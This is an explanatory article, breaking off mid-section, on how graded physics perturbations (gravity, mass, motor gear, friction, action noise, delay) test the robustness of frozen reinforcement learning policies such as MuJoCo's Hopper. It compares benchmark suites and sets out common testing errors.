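# How graded dynamics perturbations test the robustness of reinforcement learning policies

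## What a graded dynamics test is

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. In robotics, most trials take place in a physics simulator, where falls cause no damage. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the robot observes to an action. A graded dynamics test measures how much a policy's success depends on the exact physics of the simulator it was trained in. The tester stops all learning and runs the policy in altered copies of the simulator, changing gravity, limb masses, friction or motor strength from their original values by increasing amounts. The test produces a score for each size of change.

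### Hopper as a decision process

Many of these tests use Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a torso, thigh, leg and foot that moves only in a vertical plane. According to the Farama Foundation's reference page, *Hopper*, the policy receives 11 numbers every 0.008 seconds of simulated time: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of three joints, and six velocities. It returns three numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques at the joints, and the simulator computes how the robot moves. Each step earns one point for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for large torques. An episode lasts 1,000 steps (eight simulated seconds) unless the torso first sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by about 11 degrees, which usually means the robot has fallen.

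Researchers model this loop as a Markov decision process with a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward function r(s,a), and a transition function P(s'|s,a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s'. P depends on gravity, limb masses, floor friction and motor strength. Strictly, s should include everything needed to determine these probabilities, but Hopper's 11 numbers omit some of it, such as the distance already covered. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) had the same problem with many of their simulated robots. They treated the observation as the state because earlier work had shown that the observed part is enough for control.

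The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Hopper starts each episode in a slightly different posture, so the return varies even when the policy and physics stay the same, and testers average it over many episodes. J(π,P) is this mean return for policy π under transition function P.

Hopper's return combines how long the robot stays upright with how fast it moves forward. A robot that stood still for the full 1,000 steps would collect about 1,000 points, and one that hopped at two metres per second without falling would collect about 3,000. If the second robot's return drops to 1,500 under heavier gravity, it may be hopping at half a metre per second to the end, or hopping at full speed and falling halfway through. The return alone does not distinguish these cases, and the difference would matter a good deal on real hardware.

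### Dynamics shift

A dynamics shift is a change in P, so the same action in the same state now leads to a different next state. If gravity increases by 20 per cent, a Hopper that pushes off from the same posture with the same torques rises less and lands sooner. The 11 numbers the policy observes do not include gravity, so it sees only the effect on the Hopper's motion.

Every policy moved from a simulator to the real world faces such a shift, because a simulator only approximates the world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025), a survey, lists the reasons. Most simulators treat robot limbs as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate, and use simplified models of contact between surfaces. Engineers can only estimate quantities such as friction and inertia, which also change as parts wear. A policy may even come to depend on these errors and score well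 in simulation through movements that no real robot could reproduce.

The survey distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap. The dynamics part of the reality gap is the average mismatch between simulated and real next-state distributions, over the states and actions that occur in reality. The performance gap is the absolute difference between a policy's mean return in simulation and its mean return in the real world, so it depends on the policy as well as the two environments. Aljalbout and colleagues hold that engineers cannot eliminate the reality gap and do not need to, since a policy that tolerates the mismatch will still transfer. A graded test is an easy way to check that tolerance. It creates a mismatch of known size between two simulators and measures the resulting performance gap. However, the tester can vary only quantities for which the simulator has a setting.

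### The procedure

The usual test has six steps.

1. Train a policy, normally in the nominal environment, meaning the simulator with its original settings. Repeat with several random seeds, because two runs of one algorithm can end in quite different policies.
2. Freeze the policy, so that its parameters no longer change.
3. Choose one quantity, say gravity, and leave all others at nominal.
4. Set that quantity to a series of values at increasing distance from nominal. Each step on this scale is a perturbation level.
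5. Run a fixed number of episodes at every level and average the returns.
6. Compare each average with the same policy's nominal return.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a preprint with an accompanying software library, applies this scheme on a large scale. It brings together 17 robust training methods and reports results over 273 perturbation settings. For example, it tests Hopper at nominal gravity and at eight other values, from 0.9 and 1.1 times nominal out to 0.6 and 1.4 times. Chen and colleagues train each method with five seeds and run each trained policy for 20 episodes per setting, using the same evaluation seed throughout, so testing one method on Hopper's gravity takes 900 episodes. Two of the researchers, Shangding Gu and Laixi Shi, also led the earlier suite Robust-Gymnasium, so agreement between the two sources is weaker evidence than agreement between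 separate groups.

An older version of the test comes with the Real-World Reinforcement Learning suite (RWRL), software that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released with their study. They took policies trained without disturbance on four simulated systems: a pole on a cart, a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid. They then varied 15 physical parameters, including pole length, joint damping and contact friction, and in many instances the policy failed completely.

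Some methods vary the physics during training, so a policy may already have trained at, for example, 1.1 times nominal gravity. Its score at that level then measures how well it learned conditions it trained on, while the score of a policy trained only at nominal gravity measures how well it handles new ones. A comparison of methods should therefore state which test levels fall inside each method's training range.

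### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

Other experiments look similar but measure something else, because the policy keeps learning in the altered environment. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues ran both kinds. In their second set of experiments, they drew new physical parameters for every training episode, using four ranges of increasing width. For the pole on the cart, the default length was 1.0, the narrowest range was 0.9 to 1.1, and the widest was 0.3 to 3.0. Wider ranges slowed learning. These experiments measured how hard it is to train under variation, but not how a finished policy performs when the physics changes.

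*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for off-dynamics reinforcement learning, in which the learner has ample data from a source environment and a small budget of data from a target environment that differs only in its transition function. The targets include friction and gravity at 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 times the source value. This resembles a graded test with very wide steps, except that the learner also trains on data from the target. When those data come as a fixed dataset, it has 5,000 recorded transitions for a robot like Hopper, the equivalent of five full episodes. A high score at double gravity then means that the method made good use of those transitions, not that the original policy would have stayed upright.

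The term "robustness" usually applies to frozen policies. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) associates it with maintaining performance "without further training". The paper's Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS) provides six simulated control tasks with preset ranges for masses, friction and external forces.

A policy with frozen parameters can still adjust its behavior within an episode. One method in RobustRLlib gives its policy a recurrent network, a network with memory, that covers the last 100 steps, so the policy can infer a lasting disturbance from recent experience and respond to it. The policy still counts as frozen because its parameters do not change. Freezing does rule out testing with reward disturbances, because a change to the reward signal cannot alter the actions of a policy that no longer learns. Chen and colleagues therefore apply reward disturbances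 during training and test the resulting policies in the nominal environment.

### Worst case and average

Robust reinforcement learning has a standard formal goal. Let U be an uncertainty set, the range of environments over which the policy must perform well, for example all versions of Hopper with gravity between 0.6 and 1.4 times nominal. The robust objective is

max over π of [ min over P in U of J(π,P) ]

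In words: for each candidate policy, find the environment in U where its mean return is lowest, then choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest. The main alternative puts a probability distribution over U and maximises the average:

max over π of [ average over P drawn from U of J(π,P) ]

The average and the worst case can rank policies differently. Suppose policy A collects 3,000 points at eight gravity settings and 500 at the ninth, while policy B collects 2,000 at all nine. A has the better average, about 2,720, but B has a much better worst case. The choice between them depends on how likely the ninth setting is and how serious a failure there would be, and neither score measures those things.

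Common training methods differ in which of these goals they optimize. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), two standard algorithms, optimize only for high return in the training environment. PPO learns from episodes just produced by the current policy and limits the size of each update, while SAC reuses stored experience and adds a bonus for varied actions. Domain randomization optimizes the average by redrawing the physical parameters from set ranges for each training episode. Adversarial training optimizes for the worst case by adding an adversary, often a second policy that earns reward when the first one loses it. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the adversary pushes the robot with forces of limited size. Offline learning uses a fixed set of recorded transitions, without further contact with the simulator, and can take either a standard or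 a robust form.

Zouitine and colleagues varied friction, torso mass and thigh mass together in Hopper and compared RARL with TD3, a standard algorithm trained at nominal values. RARL had the higher worst-case return over the environments tested but the lower average return.

A graded test estimates J at a few points along a curve instead of carrying out the inner minimisation, and the curve may dip between those points. The true minimum over the whole uncertainty set cannot be higher than the lowest true value at the tested points, so the test can overestimate worst-case performance. Sampling noise has the opposite effect, because the lowest of several noisy averages tends to be too low. RRLS uses an even mesh over up to three parameters, which covers combinations as well as single changes, but ten values for each of three parameters would require 1,000 environments and still leave the points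 between them untested.

Good results at every constant level of gravity also do not guarantee good results when the physics change while the robot moves. A test that holds gravity constant for the whole episode corresponds to what Zouitine and colleagues call the static model of uncertainty. In the dynamic model, an adversary chooses the dynamics again at every step. The two models lead to the same robust values only for idealised uncertainty sets, in which the choice made in one state does not limit the choice in any other. A single value of gravity applies in every state, which breaks that condition.

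In exchange, the graded test shows how performance declines as the perturbation grows. A single worst-case number cannot show whether a policy weakens gradually or holds steady and then suddenly fails, and an engineer who knows roughly how wrong the simulator is may care more about this than about the worst case.

### What specifies a perturbation

A phrase such as "a 20 per cent change in motor strength" leaves much of the test unspecified. Chen and colleagues define each perturbation by seven fields. The table gives their values for three Hopper tests from the paper's grids. The actuator gear is the factor that converts a command into motor torque.

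| Field | Heavier gravity | Action noise | Weakening motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: where it enters | Dynamics | Action | Dynamics |
| Factor: which quantity | Gravity | The three commands | Actuator gear |
| Mode: how it arises | Fixed value | Random | Changing over time |
| Magnitude | 1.2 times nominal | Standard deviation 0.10 | Down to 0.8 times nominal |
| Resampling: how often it changes at random | Never | Every step | Never |
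| Schedule | None | None | Straight-line decline over 1,000 steps |
| Seed | Not needed | Fixes the random draws | Not needed |

The same grid also contains a test with the gear at 0.8 from the first step and another in which the gear swings between 0.8 and 1.2 every 500 steps. All three could be called a 20 per cent change. A policy that works with constantly weak motors may still fail when their strength keeps changing, so results for changes of the same nominal size are comparable only if the mode, resampling and schedule also match.

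The mode can also be adversarial, where the tester fixes only the maximum size of the disturbance, and an optimiser or a simple rule chooses it in response to what the policy does. For example, a rule might shift each command slightly against the direction the policy has just chosen. Random noise of the same size, by contrast, pushes in a helpful direction about as often as a harmful one.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) classifies disturbances differently, by where they act. In its suite of more than sixty tasks, the tester can place a "disruptor" at one or more of three points: the policy's observations, the actions before they reach the robot, and the environment itself. The disturbance can be random or adversarial at any of the three. An environment disruptor can also change the robot's own build or apply an outside disturbance such as wind. The tester sets whether a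 disruptor acts at every step, once per episode or at some other interval.

Whether action noise changes the dynamics depends on which action the definition uses. Chen and colleagues define a dynamics shift by the action that the robot executes, so noise added to the command leaves P unchanged. If the action is instead the command that the policy issued, the distribution of next states becomes the average of P(s'|s,ã) over all the executed actions ã that the noise can produce. The policy controls only its command, so for testing purposes command noise acts as a change in dynamics. Sensor noise does not, because the robot still responds to each action exactly as before.

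## Changing the robot's physics in the simulator

Gravity, mass and motor strength all change the transition function P through the equation of motion, which the simulator solves at every time step. For a single limb turning about one joint, the equation is

(I + m·d² + A)·θ̈ = k·u − b·θ̇ − m·g·d·cos θ

The bracket on the left is the limb's total resistance to angular acceleration, θ̈. The limb has mass m, and its centre of mass lies at distance d from the joint. I is its rotational inertia about that centre, which is larger when the mass is more spread out. A is the armature, the inertia of the motor's spinning parts as it acts at the joint. On the right, k·u is the motor torque, the command u multiplied by the actuator gear k. The damping term b·θ̇ resists motion in proportion to the joint's speed, and the last term is the torque from gravity g on a limb at angle θ above the horizontal.

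A whole robot follows the same pattern with more terms:

M(q)·q̈ + c(q, q̇) + G(q) = k·u − b·q̇ + J(q)ᵀ·F

Here q lists all joint angles and the position of the body. The inertia matrix M(q) replaces the bracket, because accelerating one limb also pulls on the others. The term c(q, q̇) covers the centrifugal and Coriolis forces of fast movement, and G(q) covers gravity. F is the contact forces at the feet or gripper, which J(q)ᵀ converts into joint torques. The sideways part of F at a foot cannot exceed the floor's friction coefficient times the force pressing the foot down. Body dimensions affect almost every term, since they determine where the mass is and where the feet touch the ground.

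| Change | Walking robot | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Higher gravity | Jumps are lower and shorter, and the legs carry more weight | The arm sags unless the motors push harder |
| More mass, same shape | The legs carry more weight, and the body is harder to speed up or stop | Lifting takes more torque, and the arm is slower to start and stop |
| More damping | The swinging leg loses speed and may land late | The arm moves more slowly but overshoots less |
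| More armature | The joints respond sluggishly, at no extra weight | The arm is slower to start and stop, at no extra weight |
| Lower gear | Push-off is weaker for the same command | The arm lifts less for the same command |
| Lower contact friction | The feet slip | Objects slide further or escape the gripper |
| Longer limb | The foot meets the ground earlier than expected | The gripper misses its target at the same joint angles |

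Some of these changes test nearly the same thing. In a robot without damping, joint friction or armature, multiplying every mass and inertia by 1.25 produces the same motion as multiplying the gear by 0.8, because both divide the acceleration that a command can produce by 1.25. Raising gravity changes the robot's path through the air even at the same take-off speed, whereas making the robot uniformly heavier does not. At 1.2 times nominal gravity, the same take-off speed gives only 83 per cent of the usual height and flight time, so the leg has less time to swing forward.

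Lowering the friction coefficient often has little effect until it crosses a threshold. If a gait never needs a sideways force above half the vertical force, lowering the coefficient from 1.0 to 0.6 changes very little, but lowering it to 0.4 makes the foot slip.

### Motors at 80 per cent of their strength

Suppose a movement needs the torque that a command of 0.9 produces at nominal gear. At 0.8 times nominal gear, the same command produces only 80 per cent of that torque. To make up the difference, the command would have to rise to 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, but the simulator clips commands to the range from −1 to 1, so the motor can deliver at most 11 per cent less torque than the movement needs.

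The test therefore combines two difficulties. For nominal commands up to 0.8, a policy could compensate exactly by sending 1.25 times as much. But a frozen policy cannot observe the gear, so it sends a larger command only if it happens to respond that way to the observations the lagging limb produces. For nominal commands above 0.8, no policy can compensate.

A gear of 1.2 times nominal poses only the first difficulty. The policy can still produce every nominal torque with 83 per cent of the usual command, so if it falls, it has pushed too hard. A failure at 1.2 therefore reflects the policy, but a failure at 0.8 may reflect the limits of the hardware, even though both settings are equally far from nominal. Training a new policy at 0.8 would give some idea of how much return is still achievable there.

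### From a parameter to a running simulation

Most of these suites run on MuJoCo, a physics engine that stores gravity, masses, friction coefficients and gears as numbers in a model of the robot. Zouitine and colleagues add two methods to the standard environment interface, `get_params` and `set_params`, which read and write these numbers. Everything else in RRLS that varies the physics, including domain randomization and the adversary, works through the same interface.

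For example, RRLS lists a reference value of 3.53 kilograms for the mass of Hopper's torso. A test at 1.2 times that value works as follows.

1. Read the nominal mass and store a copy.
2. Multiply the copy by 1.2, which gives 4.24 kilograms.
3. Write the new mass to the model.
4. Update whatever depends on it. At fixed shape, the torso's rotational inertia also grows by 1.2. MuJoCo keeps some further quantities that it calculated when it loaded the model, such as the combined mass of each limb and everything attached to it, and its function `mj_setConst` recalculates them.
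5. Reset the robot to a starting posture.
6. Run the frozen policy, then restore the nominal values before the next level.

The stored copy in step 1 prevents the changes from compounding. If the program multiplied the current value instead, a test at 1.2 that followed a test at 1.1 would run at 1.32 times the original value.

Multiplication also cannot change a parameter whose nominal value is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore provide a "scale" operator, which multiplies a parameter by a ratio, and a "set" operator, which assigns it a value. In a maze task where the policy steers a ball, they set dry friction to values of 10 newtons and above.

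The Robust-Gymnasium suite uses a different interface, in which the program passes the disturbance settings to the environment along with each action. Its documentation page, Robust Gymnasium's *Robust MuJoCo Tasks*, gives formulas for gravity and wind in Ant, a four-legged robot. The fixed version sets gravity to 14.715 metres per second squared, 1.5 times the normal 9.81, and wind to 1.0. The varying version uses

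gravity = 14.715 + 4.905·sin(0.5·i)

wind = 1.0 + 0.2·sin(0.5·i)

Gravity thus varies between one and two times normal. The effect on the robot depends on the counter i, which is described in the documentation as the training step number but named `i_episode` in the code. The sine repeats after about 12.6 counts. If i counts episodes, gravity stays constant within each episode and changes gradually over a cycle of about a dozen episodes. If i counts control steps, which last 0.05 seconds in the standard Ant task, gravity doubles and returns to normal in about 0.6 seconds. Gu and colleagues, who give the same formulas in their paper, describe the noise as entering "during each step", which fits the faster version. The variable name fits the slower version better, and so does a companion formula that varies the length of Hopper's torso, since a torso that changed length several times within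 one run would be unrealistic.

The published code lines calculate gravity and wind but do not show how the values reach the simulator. This omission matters for wind because MuJoCo treats wind as the velocity of the surrounding air, which affects the simulation only if the air's density or viscosity is above zero. Both are zero by default, so a program that sets only the wind speed may have no effect.

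### What "morphology" scales

Body dimensions are harder to change than gravity. Lengthening a thigh also moves the knee, lower leg and foot, and it may change the thigh's mass. Researchers usually edit the robot's model file and reload it. MuJoCo recalculates mass and inertia from the new shape if the file specifies density, but the longer limb keeps its old mass if the file specifies mass directly.

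These choices strongly affect the size of the perturbation. If every dimension of a limb grows by a factor of 1.2 at fixed density, its volume and mass grow by a factor of 1.2³ ≈ 1.73. Rotational inertia is proportional to mass times length squared, so it grows by 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49. The torque needed to hold the limb level is proportional to mass times length, so it grows by 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07. The table compares this with three other readings of "1.2 times nominal" for a long, thin limb.

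| What grows by 1.2 | Mass | Rotational inertia | Torque to hold the limb level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dimension, density fixed | 1.73 | 2.49 | 2.07 |
| Length only, thickness and density fixed | 1.20 | 1.73 | 1.44 |
| Length only, mass fixed | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.20 |
| Mass only | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

With the motors unchanged, the first version demands far more of them than the last.

Chen and colleagues scale a factor called "morphology" by a ratio in simulations of three runners (Hopper and two others), a robot arm and a racing car. Their paper does not specify which lengths, masses or inertias the ratio multiplies. The largest ratio for the runners is 1.4, which would make a limb's inertia 5.4 times nominal if it applied to every dimension at fixed density, but only 1.4 times nominal if it applied to mass alone. Readers therefore cannot tell from the paper alone how severe the test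 is, and the morphology results are hard to compare with those for gravity at the same ratio.

In the other suites, the parameters specify which part changes. Robust Gymnasium varies torso and foot lengths, with midpoints of 0.4 and 0.39 for Hopper, but its documentation does not state whether their masses change too. The RWRL suite of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues can change the walker's thigh or torso length, the quadruped's shin length and the humanoid's head size. The mass of the cart's pole and the density of the quadruped's torso are separate parameters, and the suite has no parameters for gravity or motor strength. The default sets in RRLS include no body dimensions, so they do not test how a policy handles changes such as a longer leg.

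### Fixed, redrawn and drifting values

A tester can hold the changed value fixed for the whole test, draw a new one before each episode, or change it while the robot moves. Holding it fixed is the standard graded test and gives a separate score for each value.

Domain randomization draws the simulator's physical parameters at random. In RRLS, a wrapper (a layer of code around the environment) draws them uniformly from the allowed range by default, but the user can supply another rule. Chen and colleagues also offer sampling on a logarithmic scale, which makes half the nominal value as likely as double. In their domain-randomized SAC for Hopper, gravity, morphology and gear each take an independent random value at reset and keep it until the episode ends.

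Dulac-Arnold and colleagues compare two schedules for varying a physical parameter between episodes. The uniform schedule draws each episode's value independently. The cyclic schedule adds a random positive amount after every episode and resets the value to the lower limit once it reaches the upper one. They intend it to imitate equipment that wears out and is then repaired or replaced. For the narrowest range of pole lengths, 0.9 to 1.1, the standard deviation is 0.02. If each increase is the absolute value of a normal draw with mean zero, the average step is 0.016 and a full cycle takes about 13 episodes.

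That slow drift interested Dulac-Arnold and colleagues because it gives a learning algorithm a chance to adapt. For a frozen policy that carries no memory between episodes, the pole length is constant within each episode, so average return depends on how often each length occurs and not on the order. For frozen policies, a schedule that changes the dynamics between episodes therefore measures the same thing as a set of fixed tests, but in less detail because it combines the results from different levels.

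Changing the physics within an episode tests the policy in a new way. In the gear tests of Chen and colleagues, the gear averages 0.9 over the full 1,000-step ramp down to 0.8, and 1.0 over a full cycle between 0.8 and 1.2, so both are milder on average than a constant 0.8. A Hopper that falls 300 steps into the ramp has never had a gear below 0.94. Of the three tests, only the cycle makes the policy cope with motors that are sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong.

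In a random walk, each new value is the previous one plus a small random change. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.002 and the value has no limits, it typically ends up about 0.06 from its start after 1,000 steps. This distance varies widely between episodes, so a fair comparison tests every policy on the same set of random walks.

Some parameters are unsuited to rapid change. If a program doubles a limb's mass in mid-swing without changing its velocity, the limb's kinetic energy also doubles, with no physical source for the added energy. Changing a motor's gear doesn't have this side effect, because it affects only the energy the motor adds from then on.

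### Errors that spoil a comparison

MuJoCo stores mass and rotational inertia separately, and the most common mistake is to change the mass but not the inertia. The error is small for small changes. For a uniform rod turning about one end, a quarter of the total resistance to rotation comes from the stored inertia I and three quarters from m·d², so raising only the mass by 20 per cent raises the total by 15 per cent instead of 20. But RRLS allows a torso mass as low as 0.1 kilograms, less than 3 per cent of nominal. If only the mass of a rod were reduced that far, the rod would keep 27 per cent of its original resistance, nearly ten times too much for its weight, and the policy would be tested on a body that no ordinary material could form.

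Resizing a robot can also make its starting position and termination rule unsuitable. Hopper normally starts with its torso at a height of about 1.25 metres, and the episode ends if the torso sinks to 0.7. At 0.6 times its normal size, the robot stands only 0.75 metres tall, so bending its knee slightly counts as a fall. At 1.4 times, it stands 1.75 metres tall and can sink to 40 per cent of its height before the episode ends. If the program also keeps the original starting height, the small robot starts half a metre above the floor and the large one starts with its foot half a metre below it. Scaling the starting height and the threshold with the body avoids these problems, but the results can no longer be compared with those from tests that kept the original rule.

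A return can fall even though the robot moves exactly as before. The reward for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with six motors, includes a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared commands. If all six commands have size 0.8, the penalty comes to 384 points over 1,000 steps. At 0.8 times nominal gear, the same torques require commands of size 1.0, which raises the penalty to 600 points and lowers the return by 216. The effect is negligible for Hopper, whose penalty has a weight of only 0.001. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend recording the separate parts of a reward when evaluating a policy, which would reveal this kind of loss.

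Other mistakes make a policy look more robust than it is. By default, MuJoCo uses the larger of the two friction coefficients when two surfaces touch. If a tester lowers the floor's friction but leaves a high value on the foot, the contact friction stays the same and the policy passes every level. Changes left over from an earlier test can also distort the nominal baseline. The example script for Robust Gymnasium finishes by copying one XML file over another, even after a user interrupts it, which suggests that the suite edits the robot's model file on disk and restores it afterwards. If the operating system kills the program before that step, the next "nominal" run may use a modified robot.

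Two quick checks catch many of these errors. With a ratio of 1.0 and the same random seed, the altered environment should reproduce the nominal return exactly. With an extreme ratio, the same command from the same state should lead to a visibly different next state, in the direction the equation of motion predicts.

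## Disturbing actions, timing and external forces

A tester can also leave the robot and its surroundings unchanged and alter the policy's commands before they reach the motors. Let a_t be the command the policy issues at step t, and ã_t the action the simulator executes. In the nominal environment, ã_t = a_t. The table lists the common non-adversarial disturbances. The last one, a timed push, acts directly on the robot's body rather than on the commands.

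| Disturbance | Formula | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | ã_t = a_t + e_t, with e_t normal around zero | Standard deviation σ |
| Uniform noise | ã_t = a_t + e_t, with e_t uniform between −w and w | Half-width w |
| Constant offset | ã_t = a_t + b | Size of b |
| Random replacement | ã_t = a random action with probability p, otherwise a_t | Probability p |
| Delay | ã_t = a_(t−k) | k steps, or k times the step length in milliseconds |
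| Variable control period | a_t lasts for Δt₀ + ξ_t, with ξ_t random and positive | Mean extra time in milliseconds |
| Timed push | Force +F or −F on one body part for m out of every n steps | F in newtons, together with m and n |

The same noise setting can produce disturbances of different sizes, depending on the distribution. Uniform noise of half-width w has a standard deviation of only w/√3. Chen and colleagues test Hopper with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.10 and with uniform noise between −0.10 and 0.10, whose standard deviation is 0.058. The Gaussian noise also has larger extremes. In 1,000 steps with three motors, about eight of its 3,000 draws will exceed 0.30 in size, while no uniform draw can exceed 0.10.

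*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, perturbs actions at low, medium and high levels of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Each number is the standard deviation for Gaussian noise, the half-width for uniform noise and the size of the shift for a constant bias. At the medium level, the constant shift is therefore 0.10 at every step, but the typical error from uniform noise is little more than half that. The benchmark's robustness curves come from evaluations at intervals during training, so they do not describe a single frozen policy.

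In the Robust-Gymnasium paper, Gu and colleagues use Gaussian action noise of 0.1 and 0.15 on HalfCheetah, and 0.15 and 0.3 on the two-legged Walker2d. OmniPiano uses similar levels, but Shangding Gu worked on both, so the choices are not independent. The Robust-Gymnasium paper calls its noise values standard deviations in its experiments but calls the same parameter a variance where it defines observation noise. A variance of 0.1 would mean a standard deviation of 0.32, so anyone repeating the tests should check the code.

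### Action noise as a change in dynamics

Command noise amounts to a change in the transition function. If the tester draws the noise e afresh at every step from a probability density q(e), the new function is the average

P̃(s'|s,a) = ∫ P(s'|s,a+e)·q(e) de

For example, if the noise is −0.1 or +0.1 with equal probability, then after a command of 0.5 the next state is s' with probability ½·P(s'|s,0.4) + ½·P(s'|s,0.6).

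The reward must be averaged over the noise in the same way, because in Gu and colleagues' formulation it depends on the executed action. For HalfCheetah, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the expected penalty for large commands by 0.1 × 6 × 0.01 = 0.006 per step, or 6 points per episode. A policy has the same mean return in the old simulator with action noise as in a new simulator that uses the transition function P̃ and the averaged reward, without action noise.

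This equivalence depends on errors being drawn independently at each step. If an error persists from one step to the next, its current value affects later transitions, so the state must include it for the process to have a transition function.

Action noise also covers only a small part of the possible changes in dynamics. Hopper's motors turn its joints, and joint torques cannot change the path of its centre of mass while it is in the air. Heavier gravity changes that path, so no amount of action noise can reproduce its effect. Chen and colleagues separately test random errors added directly to the simulated state at every step, with standard deviations of 0.001 for positions and 0.01 for velocities. These errors can shift or tilt the body in ways that the motors cannot.

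### The command range and the order of clipping

The size of action noise has to be judged against the range of the command. Hopper's commands run from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.1 is a tenth of the maximum, or 20 newton-metres in the standard model, which has a gear of 200. The standard simulated humanoid's commands run only from −0.4 to 0.4, so the same noise is a quarter of the maximum. In OmniPiano, the commands are target joint positions, so an error of 0.1 puts a finger slightly out of place instead of slightly changing the torque. For the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by stating torque noise as a percentage of the motor's limit, with 10 per cent in training and 20 per cent in the test.

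A policy network can also output numbers outside the permitted range, which the software then clips to the nearest limit. The tester can add noise before or after this step:

before: ã = clip(a + e)

after: ã = clip(a) + e

In the second case, the executed action can exceed the limit unless the simulator clips it again, as MuJoCo does in the standard Hopper model. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the executed action for Gaussian noise of 0.1.

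| Policy's output | Noise before clipping | Noise after clipping | Noise after clipping, then clipped again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 ± 0.10 | 0.50 ± 0.10 | 0.50 ± 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.96 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.10 | 0.96 ± 0.06 |
| 1.3 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.10 | 0.96 ± 0.06 |

If a policy outputs 1.3 and the maximum command is 1, noise added before clipping has almost no effect, because only a draw below −0.3 changes the command. This affects comparisons between algorithms, because PPO programs usually leave the policy's output unbounded and clip it afterwards, whereas SAC normally squashes it into the range. A PPO policy that often outputs values far above the maximum is therefore less affected by noise added before clipping, and its good score may have little to do with how well it corrects errors.

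In their Hopper tests with action noise of 0.10, Chen and colleagues add the noise after clipping the action. In a test that combines several disturbances, they add noise of 0.06 before clipping, so the two settings differ in the kind of disturbance as well as its size.

### Noise, offsets and feedback

Independent zero-mean errors partly cancel over time. If each has a standard deviation of 0.1, their mean over n steps has a standard deviation of 0.1/√n, which is 0.01 over 100 steps. A constant offset of 0.05 still averages 0.05 over 100 steps, five times that standard deviation.

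The total effect of the noise still grows. If the robot executes a fixed list of commands without correcting itself, and its errors simply add up, 100 steps of this noise produce a total with a standard deviation of 1.0, while the offset totals exactly 5.0. The offset exceeds the typical noise total after four steps.

A policy that responds to observations does correct itself, and this can reverse the ranking. Let x_t be the robot's deviation from its intended path, c the fraction of the deviation that the controller removes at each step, and d_t the new disturbance:

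x_(t+1) = (1 − c)·x_t + d_t

Under a constant offset b, the deviation settles at b/c. Under independent noise, it varies around zero with a standard deviation of σ/√(c(2 − c)).

| Fraction corrected per step | Deviation from an offset of 0.05 | Typical deviation from noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The offset does more harm than the noise when feedback is weak, but the noise does more harm when feedback is strong, because the controller can correct an error only after it has occurred. The averaging argument therefore shows that offsets and noise are different tests, but not which is harder for a given policy.

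A controller that sums past deviations and adjusts its command accordingly can cancel a constant offset completely if the motors have enough range left. It cannot cancel independent noise this way, because past draws contain no information about the next one. A frozen policy without memory keeps no such sum, although a recurrent policy may have learned to do something similar.

This equation also leaves out the important fact that a real walking robot can fall. For Hopper, 100 steps last 0.8 seconds, and a few errors in the same direction may tip it over long before the average approaches zero. The direction of the offset also matters. Chen and colleagues add 0.05 to all three of Hopper's motor commands, and subtracting 0.05 could produce a quite different result.

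The effective strength of the noise also depends on the control rate. Hopper receives 125 commands per second and the piano-playing hands receive 20. Over one second, noise with standard deviation 0.1 has a mean that varies by about 0.009 for Hopper and 0.022 for the hands, so the same noise level leaves 2.5 times as much error in the hands' commands after averaging.

### Replacing actions at random

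In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), working independently of the other three groups, study a training method that gradually enlarges the uncertainty set. When they test the trained policies, each action has probability p of being replaced entirely by a uniform draw from the action space, with p set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. Because the draw covers each robot's permitted range, p does not need rescaling for a humanoid with smaller commands.

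For commands between −1 and 1, the random action averages zero, so the mean executed action is (1 − p)·a. Replacement with p = 0.2 thus weakens the motors by 20 per cent on average, much like a gear of 0.8, and adds noise on top. The variance of that noise is

p/3 + p(1 − p)·a²

At p = 0.1, the standard deviation ranges from 0.18 for a command of zero to 0.35 for a command at the limit. Even this mildest level is therefore more severe than OmniPiano's highest Gaussian noise level of 0.15, if that noise applies to the same range. Standard PPO's mean return on Hopper falls from 789.5 at p = 0.1 to 248.3 at p = 0.5, but these results cannot show how well the policy performs under small execution errors.

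The errors also follow a different pattern from those of Gaussian noise, which disturbs every step slightly. At p = 0.1, Hopper executes its own command exactly on about nine steps in ten and an unrelated one on the rest, each lasting 8 milliseconds.

### Delay and balance

Under a delay of k control steps, the simulator executes the command from k steps earlier. At the start of an episode there is no earlier command, so Chen and colleagues repeat the first one until the delay has filled:

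ã_t = a_(max(t−k, 0))

Each Hopper step lasts 8 milliseconds, so delays of one, two and five steps last 8, 16 and 40 milliseconds. Converting steps to milliseconds matters because robots run at different rates. The G1 receives a new command every 20 milliseconds, so its hardest delay test, four steps, lasts 80 milliseconds, or ten Hopper steps.

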